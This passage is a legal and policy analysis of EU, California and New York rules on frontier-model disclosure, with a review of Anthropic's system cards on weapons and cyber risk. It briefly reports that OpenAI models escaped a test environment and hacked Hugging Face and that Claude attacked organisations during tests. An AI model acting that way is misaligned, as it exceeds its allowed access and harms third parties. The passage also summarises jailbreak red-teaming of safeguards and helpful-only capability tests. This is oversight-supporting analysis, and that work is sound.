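The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

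One set of requests covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety and security, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test models and how they monitored models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). These questions concern process, and nothing in her account suggests that the AI Office asked companies which type of claim supported their conclusions.

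The Commission then turned to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes Anthropic's incidents to a testing partner's configuration error, which gave the model real internet access.

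Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that on Friday, November 6, the AI Office had sent both companies specific questions about these events, while Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach to October. Both dates may be right, since KultureGeek mentions two requests to each company, with replies on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments. To answer the last question well, the developers would have to distinguish a failed test environment from a model's tendency to go beyond its task, because the two need different remedies.

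Whether the Act covers these incidents is uncertain. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission can cite Article 55(1)(b), which includes risks from a model's development, while the companies can cite the Act's research exemptions. The Code doesn't require a Model Report until a model is about to go on the market, so when a model escapes during testing, its developer may not yet have had to justify anything about it to the AI Office.

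On December 4, Bloomberg reported (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*), citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced findings or fines by then, so it is still unclear how detailed a justification it will demand.

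Much depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to examine what it receives. In 2025 the Code's chairs supported proposals for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and 200 implementing the Act overall. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An official said in March that larger providers had also been slow to share information before the enforcement powers applied (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

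Outsiders can do little to make up for a shortage of staff. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But they don't normally see the Model Report, so they would struggle to show that a developer had called a model incapable while relying on a filter.

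## What California and New York make a developer disclose

California and New York require a large developer that releases a frontier model to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Neither state requires a developer to explain why, given those results, it considers the model's risk acceptable. The states also receive nothing like the Code's Model Report. Apart from incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use, state officials normally see only what the public sees.

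### The transparency report, item by item

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and New York's section 1421, which takes its present wording from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), require almost the same contents in a transparency report. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold doesn't have to disclose more in the report. Its report might include a ban on using the model for weapons work, but it doesn't have to cover whether the model could do such work.

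A large frontier developer must also summarise four things. The statements in the middle column are invented.

| Required summary | What a developer might write | What a reader still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework | "We tested the model on weapons-related tasks" | Which version of the model the testers used |
| The results of those assessments | "The model did not reach our threshold" | Whether the model failed the tasks or refused them |
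| How far third-party evaluators took part | "An outside firm tested the model for two weeks" | What access the firm had and what it found |
| Other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework | "We applied our safeguards for biological risk" | Whether the release depended on those safeguards |

The first two items cover assessments that the developer conducts "pursuant to" its own framework. If the framework provides only for tests of the released product, the developer could argue that a test of a helpful-only version falls outside the required summary. By writing the framework, the developer therefore largely determines what appears in the report.

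The third item requires a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but not what they found. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. A developer that used them need not disclose whether they could test a version of the model without refusals, or whether their contract prevented them from publishing their findings.

Only the fourth item could cover mitigations, because the framework must describe how the developer applies them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, described the report as including mitigation steps and evaluations of their effectiveness. That reading is sensible, but it goes further than the statute, whose list of the report's contents doesn't mention mitigations.

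The four items don't include the developer's reasons for its conclusion. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office a detailed justification and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. In California or New York, a developer could write that it tested the model under its framework, found the risk low, involved an outside firm and applied the safeguards the framework calls for. That would arguably cover all four items, but a reader couldn't tell whether the risk would be low without the safeguards.

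Developers usually publish much more than the two laws require. Both laws accept a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, and California expressly encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. But the extra material is voluntary unless the developer's framework promises it, so a company could lawfully cut it from its system cards.

### How much detail the framework must contain

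The two laws differ more in what they require of the framework. California requires it to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations and the use of third parties, while New York requires it to describe "in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten.

A developer can describe its "approach" with a statement of principle, such as that it sets thresholds with expert advice and tests its models against them. Describing how it "handles" thresholds seems to call for an account of what its staff actually do. Because New York also requires this description to be "in detail", a New York framework should cover at least the choices that decide a test's outcome, such as whether testers use a version of the model without refusals and what tools they give it. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether a model rated "below the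 threshold" failed the tasks or declined them.

The drafting history suggests that the difference is deliberate. In July 2025, SB 53 still required "specific detail". The legislature then dropped the phrase. According to the September analysis, three business associations welcomed the change in the level of detail, though they continued to seek amendments. A California court would therefore have some difficulty reading the requirement back in. New York adopted much of California's text in 2026 but added "in detail".

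New York's stronger wording applies only to the framework. Both laws require "summaries" in the transparency report. New York's wording could still have a considerable effect in California, because a developer will probably publish one framework for both states that meets the stricter standard.

Both laws require a justification in one situation, when a large developer materially changes its framework. The developer must then publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A developer that raised its danger threshold from 50% of a set of tasks to 70% would have to give its reasons in public. It would not have to justify the release if it kept the threshold at 50% and released a model that scored 60%, relying on a filter.

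### Which of the four scores a report could omit

In the invented example, the model completed 60% of weapons-related tasks without safeguards, above the danger threshold of 50%. The released version completed 4% for ordinary users and 35% for a determined attacker, or 2% with an output filter. A transparency report could probably omit all these scores and still comply with both laws, because a summary of results need not contain numbers. The facts it must disclose depend on the framework.

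Suppose the framework calls for testing a version without refusals against the thresholds. The 60% is then the result of the required assessment, and a fair summary has to disclose that the model reached the threshold. The refusals and the filter should appear among the "other steps", since the framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations based on that result. The developer could omit the 35% and the 2%, in which case readers would learn that it relies on safeguards but not how well they work.

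Now suppose the framework provides for testing the model as released. The result is then 4%, and the developer can write that the model did not reach the threshold. The developer may also have no mitigations to report, because the model never triggered any under the developer's own method. The report would omit the 60%, the 35% and the 2% but still follow the framework.

This second framework fits badly with the requirement that thresholds concern capabilities, but neither law expressly rules it out. In New York, the framework should at least be detailed enough for an attentive reader to discover that the testers used the released model, while a reader of a California framework might not be able to tell.

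If the developer published its full evaluation and blacked out the 35% for security reasons, it would have to describe the character of the redaction, justify it and keep the original for five years. These duties probably wouldn't apply if it left the 35% out of a short summary, because the omission wouldn't count as a redaction.

### What earlier versions of the bills required

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their reasoning. SB 53 followed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency about developers' *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

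The first version of SB 53 to implement this recommendation required a developer to disclose its reasoning for deciding to deploy, but only if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could have avoided the duty by concluding that there was none. In July 2025 the bill's author accepted amendments that removed this condition. The amendments appear in an earlier analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of July 16.

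| Subject | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment results | The results, and why the information gathered leads to them | A summary of the results |
| Decision to release | The reasoning, the process and the limitations of the assessments | No such item in the report |
| Thresholds | Whether the model has reached one, and what the developer did about it | No separate item in the report |
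| Outside evaluators | Their access and independence, and any constraints on their work or on what they could disclose | How far they took part |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

Under the July text, the invented developer would have had to publicly disclose that its model had reached the weapons threshold, what it had done in response, and why it released the model anyway. It would almost certainly have had to mention the refusals and the filter. The text didn't use the terms inability, propensity or safeguard, but a reader could usually have worked out which claim a developer was making.

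The July version also separated capability from harm more clearly than the enacted law does. It defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do certain things, such as give expert-level help with a weapon or evade its developer's control. A catastrophic risk required an incident involving such a capability. A developer would have had to tell the attorney general when a model reached one of its danger thresholds for the first time. Another amendment would have required an inability claim for models that a developer leaves out of its safety protocol altogether. The developer would have had to explain that these models were incapable of posing a material catastrophic risk, whereas the previous wording required it to explain only that they did not pose one.

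Most of this was out of the bill by September. According to the committee's analysis that month, the changes addressed opposition concerns by, among other things, simplifying the disclosure requirements and merging "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The analysis still quotes the working group on the value of safety cases, although the bill no longer contained the clause based on that recommendation.

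New York's legislation changed even more. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* is the RAISE bill as introduced, before the amendments that the legislature made prior to passing it in June 2025. It required a "safety and security protocol", which the version that passed kept in some form. As introduced, the bill had four features that bear on the grounds for calling a model safe:

- The protocol had to describe in detail how testing assessed whether someone could misuse the model, modify it or combine it with other software. Modification would include training the refusals away, so this came close to a rule that testers must look behind refusals.
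- The developer had to keep records of its tests and results, detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure. It did not have to publish them.
- The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to readily ascertain whether the developer had followed it.
- The developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The last rule would have given developers a strong incentive to work out why their risk was reasonable, since they might have had to defend that conclusion in court, but it would not have required them to publish their reasons. The 2026 rewrite replaced the original article with one modelled largely on California's and kept only one of these features, a general requirement for detail.

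### Would "the model cannot" be a false statement?

Neither law requires a reason, but both restrict what a developer may claim. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

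Suppose the invented developer writes that its model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". There is a strong argument that this breaches the ban:

1. The sentence concerns catastrophic risk, because the definition includes expert-level help with creating a biological weapon.
2. It is false if the tasks are a fair measure of such help, because the model completed 60% of them once testers removed its refusals.
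3. It is material. Anyone who believed it would see no reason to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights, which are the main ways this model could contribute to an attack.
4. The developer had seen the 60% score, so it would struggle to show good faith.

The developer's best reply is that neither law specifies which version of a model such a statement is about. Since New York counts later fine-tuning as part of training, the developer could argue that "the model" is the finished product, which refuses, and that the helpful-only copy is a research tool it never released. On this reading, the developer carelessly wrote "cannot" when it meant "does not".

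This reply would probably fail in this example, because the released version also completed 35% of the tasks for a determined attacker. It would be stronger if the developer had written about the product with its filter running, which completed only 2% for the same attacker. Even then, "cannot" would be an overstatement, though a court might not consider it material.

The good-faith exception gives developers an unfortunate incentive to test less, because the less a developer knows about its model, the more easily it can show good faith. For example, a developer that never built a helpful-only version, never hired anyone to attack the model, and knows only that the model completed 4% of the tasks might honestly believe that the model is incapable.

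The statement must also be reasonable, which limits this problem. The tests would show the model refusing, and a competent evaluator knows that a refusal isn't evidence of inability. If most competitors test without refusals, a court could also use their practice to judge whether the developer's belief was reasonable. But neither law sets a testing standard, so the outcome would be hard to predict.

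Earlier drafts of these bans were different. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had no good-faith exception. New York's bill as introduced expressly included omissions, but it covered only statements that the developer knew to be false or materially misleading, and only those in or about the documents it had to produce. The enacted bans extend to any statement about catastrophic risk, presumably including one in an interview or a blog post, and the state doesn't have to prove knowledge at the outset. They don't mention omissions, so whether a developer has misled people by leaving something out depends on what it did publish.

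| What the invented developer might publish | Is it accurate? | Does it breach the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot carry out weapons-related tasks" | No | Probably |
| "The model completed 4% of weapons-related tasks, against our threshold of 50%" | Yes, for ordinary requests | Arguably, because it implies that the model lacks the capability |
| "The model is trained to refuse weapons-related requests" | Yes | Probably not, though it omits the 35% |
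| "With our safeguards in place, we consider the risk low" | It depends on the evidence for the filter | Probably not, if the developer had reasonable grounds |
| Nothing about weapons-related tests | Not applicable | Probably not, but the report may lack a required summary |

The second statement is the hardest to judge. A state could argue that comparing a score with a capability threshold implies that the score measures capability. The developer could answer that it described its test accurately. The argument for a breach seems stronger the more the developer knew about the 60%.

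The ban should discourage developers from claiming that a model can't do something when they are relying on it to refuse. A careful lawyer would replace "cannot" with "refuses" or "did not, in our tests". But the ban gives developers no incentive to explain why risk is low, and they could be penalised for giving the wrong reason, so the safest statement is a vague one that risk is low, which is also the least informative.

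States may find it easier to prove that a developer broke its own framework, for example by skipping a promised test, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, particularly in California, where the framework does not have to be detailed.

### Penalties and enforcement

From January 1, 2027, New York's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties apply only if the developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The act gives private parties no right to sue.

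California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with no increase for repeat offenders. The September analysis lists the same kinds of violation except false statements. It probably omits them for brevity, since banning false statements without a penalty would make little sense in a law that otherwise follows New York's pattern.

In both states the ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones. A company with $300 million in revenue that falsely called its model incapable would break the law but face no penalty under it. Other laws, such as those on consumer fraud, might still apply.

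The sums are small for the companies concerned. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of it and $3 million less than 0.6%. The AI Act's maximum is 3% of turnover for companies of this size. Earlier versions of both state bills were harsher:

| Version | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act as introduced | 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models, then 15% for later violations |
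| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | $10,000 for minor unknowing violations, rising to $1 million and then $10 million for knowing violations that create a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as rewritten in 2026 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Business associations opposing SB 53 reasonably objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The July version of the bill gave first-time offenders 30 days to correct minor violations, but the September summary of its enforcement provisions includes no such period.

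California can already challenge the transparency reports that developers published in 2026. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company followed its published framework than whether it told the truth about a model's capability. The dispute over OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February was about whether the company followed its framework.

A state that suspected a developer of falsely claiming its model lacked a capability would need the unpublished test results, and it might have trouble learning that they exist. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation of the disclosure rules to the attorney general. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover an outside tester who had seen the 60% score. New York's bill as introduced protected employees and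 contractors, but the rewritten article has no whistleblower provisions, leaving workers there to rely on general employment law. Neither state's law includes New York's original requirement that developers keep replicable test records.

Public information about enforcement will also be limited. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must send the legislature and the governor an annual report starting January 1, 2027, but it will anonymize and aggregate the incidents. New York's first annual report is due a year later and must present incidents in the same form.

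### New York's rulemaking power and two further bills

New York may be able to require more disclosure without a new law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the act and may adopt rules to implement it. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes requiring developers to provide information after a critical safety incident and to deliver their frameworks to the office.

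The office could use this power to require that a transparency report identify the model version behind each result. That would be a modest rule, because it would only clarify what developers must already summarise. It would also reveal when a developer's framework tests only the released model. A rule requiring developers to state whether their conclusion depends on safeguards would be more useful, but a developer could object that the legislature required only summaries and that the office can't demand justifications.

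Large developers must register by filing a statement that covers their identity, addresses, major owners and contacts, but the listed contents include nothing about how they test their models. A developer that fails to file the statement or correct false information in it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

California has no comparable rulemaking power. The July version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend to the legislature each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, who and what the law should cover. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt rules that accept equivalent federal incident reporting, but these don't affect transparency reports. To make developers publish their reasoning, the legislature would probably need to restore something like the clause it removed.

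On May 15, 2026, New York Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced two bills that would strengthen the act, and both went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. Neither could take effect before January 31, 2027, even if it became law before the act starts to apply. Either bill will lapse with the two-year legislative session if it hasn't passed by the end of 2026, and Gounardes would have to reintroduce it.

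The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would direct the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consider industry practice, national and international standards, and the laws of other jurisdictions. The bill doesn't prescribe a standard, so the office could borrow from the EU's Code, for instance by requiring testers to match the elicitation skill of the attackers they are concerned about, or to use a version with the fewest mitigations. The bill's purpose of preventing unreasonable risk goes beyond the disclosure that the act now requires.

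The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require every large developer to hire a third-party verifier each year. The verifier would report on four matters:

- Whether the developer had complied with its framework.
- Where the framework needed more clarity or detail for anyone to assess compliance.
- Whether the developer's redactions were lawful.
- Whether its statements about catastrophic risk, to the public or to officials, were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

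Until 2029, developers could choose their own verifier if neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, the office would have to accredit verifiers. The fee could not depend on the outcome, and the developer would have to give the verifier unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment. The verifier would publish a summary of its report within 60 days of completing it.

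This review might reveal the invented developer's 60% score. The verifier could report a gap if the framework didn't specify which version to test, or a violation if the developer had skipped a promised helpful-only test. The verifier would check public statements only against its own findings, which mainly concern compliance with the framework. If the framework called only for tests of the released model, and the developer ran them properly, the verifier might have no finding that contradicted the claim that the model cannot do the tasks.

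## How disclosures support conclusions about weapons and cyber misuse

The EU and state rules don't require developers to state the basis for their conclusions, so companies decide how plainly to explain it in public. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models in 2026 that they were unwilling to offer the general public without special safeguards. Both companies' conclusions about cyberattacks rely mainly on those safeguards. Anthropic's conclusion about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify because it is based on the model's weaknesses, its safeguards and a judgment about which attackers are likely to try.

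### The companies' frameworks

Anthropic sets out its own commitments on catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal duties, including those under SB 53 and the Code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". The table shortens the relevant definitions.

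| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon of this kind |
| Anthropic, cyber Tier 1 | Give meaningful help with attacks that use known techniques, while still needing people for large operations |
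| Anthropic, cyber Tier 2 | Carry out whole operations by itself, inventing new attacks and adapting to keep its access |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | With the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step |

All five definitions concern capability, and both companies consider safeguards in a separate step. Anthropic first tests its models against its thresholds, and it uses its cyber tiers to help determine which mitigations it must develop before a broad release. OpenAI strengthened its protections after it found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, at which its framework requires safeguards even for internal use.

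The published documents don't always show both steps equally clearly. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model and, less often, a risk report on how capabilities, threats and mitigations fit together across all its models. Readers may have to look in the risk report to learn why the safeguards described in a card are good enough. Anthropic also explains that it may discuss a threshold in less detail when it already has the safeguards for it, because whether the model has crossed the threshold is then "less load-bearing" for the overall risk. This is a sensible way to spend effort, and Anthropic is open about relying on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to cause harm. But the public may then learn less about a model's dangerous abilities just when those abilities are greatest.

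### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 9, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra *classifiers*, programs that detect risky topics and block the request or pass it to an older model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners that defend critical software could use it.

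For known weapons, Anthropic bases its conclusion about risk on safeguards. It treats Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident either way. The model scored 0.56 on a virology test with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91, where 0.80 marks notable performance. Anthropic would have needed compelling evidence to place the model below the threshold. It relies on classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find weaknesses), fast responses to jailbreaks and protection of the weights, and it considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

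Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 for novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. These findings are compatible because CB-2 concerns replacing rare experts, and a model can make a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed without replacing any of them.

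The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

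All six teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how the generalists would have done without it. The 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, and six teams working on one problem is a small sample. Still, if Mythos 5 gave generalists little expertise, the specialists should have won easily.

Three other tests gave mixed results:

- Five three-person teams with the model planned catastrophic biological scenarios. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.
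- Seven chemists with the model did significantly better on a novel chemical agent task than three who had only the internet. A control group of three is too small to show how large the benefit was.
- On a test of designing and predicting RNA sequences, the model matched the best of 57 human participants from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for judging the model to be below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered novel, and it had poor strategic judgment. For example, it carried out plans despite flaws it had detected in them. Anthropic couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

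Anthropic also argued that models tend to be less useful in practice than in tests, and that getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. This argument is weaker for CB-2 than it would be for a novice, because the CB-2 definition assumes a well-resourced team, which could hire both kinds of expert. Anthropic also expected better prompting and software to fix some weaknesses that testers found, such as invented citations. The model's lack of original ideas therefore supports the conclusion better than the difficulty of using it does.

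### Why Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons low

Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to everyone, even though the model was below CB-2. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted users access to the full capabilities. The conclusion about misuse by the public therefore rests on both the model's limited capabilities and the safeguards.

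Anthropic's argument is different for governments. It acknowledged that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. But it did not believe such attackers were prioritising this, or that the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. It rated the overall catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

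This last step is a judgment about what attackers want and what else is available to them, not a claim about inability, propensity or safeguards. Outsiders can hardly check it, and it could become false without any change to the model or its safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, since a summary of only the threshold and the classifiers would have omitted the weakest part of the case.

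Anthropic also handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. When it was unsure whether a model had reached CB-1, it treated the model as having the capability. When it was unsure about CB-2, it judged the model to be below the threshold but added some of the protections that a model above it might need. Applying the CB-1 approach to CB-2 would have been difficult to reconcile with a "low" rating, because Anthropic thought that a determined government might well obtain the weights.

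### One set of weights, three versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but comparing them isolates the effect of only some safeguards, because Mythos 5 still has its refusal training. On the API (the interface for software developers), Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.94% of harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error.

Anthropic used a third, helpful-only version to remove the refusals. The comparison between Mythos and Fable therefore shows mainly what the classifiers do, and the helpful-only version is the better guide to capability on subjects the model tends to refuse. Anthropic's weapons red teaming (testing by people acting as attackers) and uplift trials used an earlier helpful-only copy of Mythos 5. Anthropic expected that copy to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare them directly.

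Anthropic ran the Mythos models with safeguards off for cyber tests. The table uses three of Anthropic's benchmarks. An *exploit* is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw.

| Test, without safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16, toward a full browser exploit | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
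| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score, out of about 830 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

The scores rule out a claim that these models lack serious offensive ability. But the Firefox test omits some of the browser's normal defences, so Mythos 5.1's 98% score doesn't mean that it could break into almost any computer running Firefox.

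Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners because of its cyber capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company released a public model of the same class less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public model was slightly more capable, so only better safeguards can explain the decision to release it.

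Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in cyber Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers. It also wrote that testing the safeguards' robustness was "essential" to validating that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release. Someone who read only the classification might wrongly assume that the model was safe because it couldn't carry out whole operations by itself. Anthropic stated the deciding reason more directly than any rule requires.

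### Fable 5 under attack

Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic didn't publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that Fable 5 performs almost the same as the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fire consistently and most interfaces then switch to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic is therefore claiming that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which they could already use. Fable 5 could still help attackers under this claim, since Opus 4.8 has cyber capabilities and weaker safeguards. The claim also holds only while the classifiers work, so Anthropic and several outside groups tested them with attacks.

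| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their own safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
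| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step work, but not reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one approach to the launch safeguards | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |

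For the automated test, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 is far more capable, so when the attacker failed to get a task done, the likely reason was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability. In the earlier invented example, a low score could mean either. The 5% result is therefore a good measure of safeguards, but it doesn't measure capability.

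Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. The bug bounties support this, but participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks at scale. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Participants in the public bounty and Trajectory Labs attacked a different model with similar safeguards. AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions, but AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that the time taken doesn't measure the safeguards' relative strength.

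These results differ partly because the testers measured different things. A jailbreak that gets one answer about a software flaw may be of little use to an attacker who needs the model to work through a long operation. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber tasks at once. None of the outside testers had reported one by the June release.

Anthropic also said it expected its classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and that it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Outsiders can check a claim this specific. The safeguard claim depends on Anthropic's ability to notice and repair a failure as well as on the classifiers.

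The June card has no comparable section on attacks against the biological classifiers. Its weapons chapter focuses on what the model can do and refers readers to the risk report for the reasons behind the "low" rating for known weapons. Someone who reads only the card can therefore judge the evidence for the cyber safeguards much better than the evidence for the biological ones.

### What changed with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

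The September models follow the same arrangement, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic again treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It stated more firmly than before that the model had not reached CB-2, although it described the model as modestly more capable than Mythos 5.

Part of the explanation is that expert testers found Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5 for weapons work. Biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. The biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or lower than Mythos 5. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

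Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored marginally higher than the generalists, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. With so few teams in either exercise, the change from June could easily be due to chance.

The low expert ratings may also understate what the final model can do. The red teamers used a helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that copy than in the final version. Anthropic still considered the results relevant but had modestly less confidence in them. If removing refusals also makes a model worse at science, a helpful-only test can understate capability, which is the error it is meant to prevent. Testers could check for this by giving both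 versions the same difficult but harmless biology tasks.

On cyber, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 because it completes more and more tasks autonomously. Anthropic had not yet seen the model develop novel attacks.

The public version's safeguards became narrower. They now let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic considers mainly useful to defenders, but still block the same search in compiled programs. The classifiers also block fewer harmless requests. A published rate of successful attacks therefore depends partly on what the company counts as an attack, and that definition can change between models.

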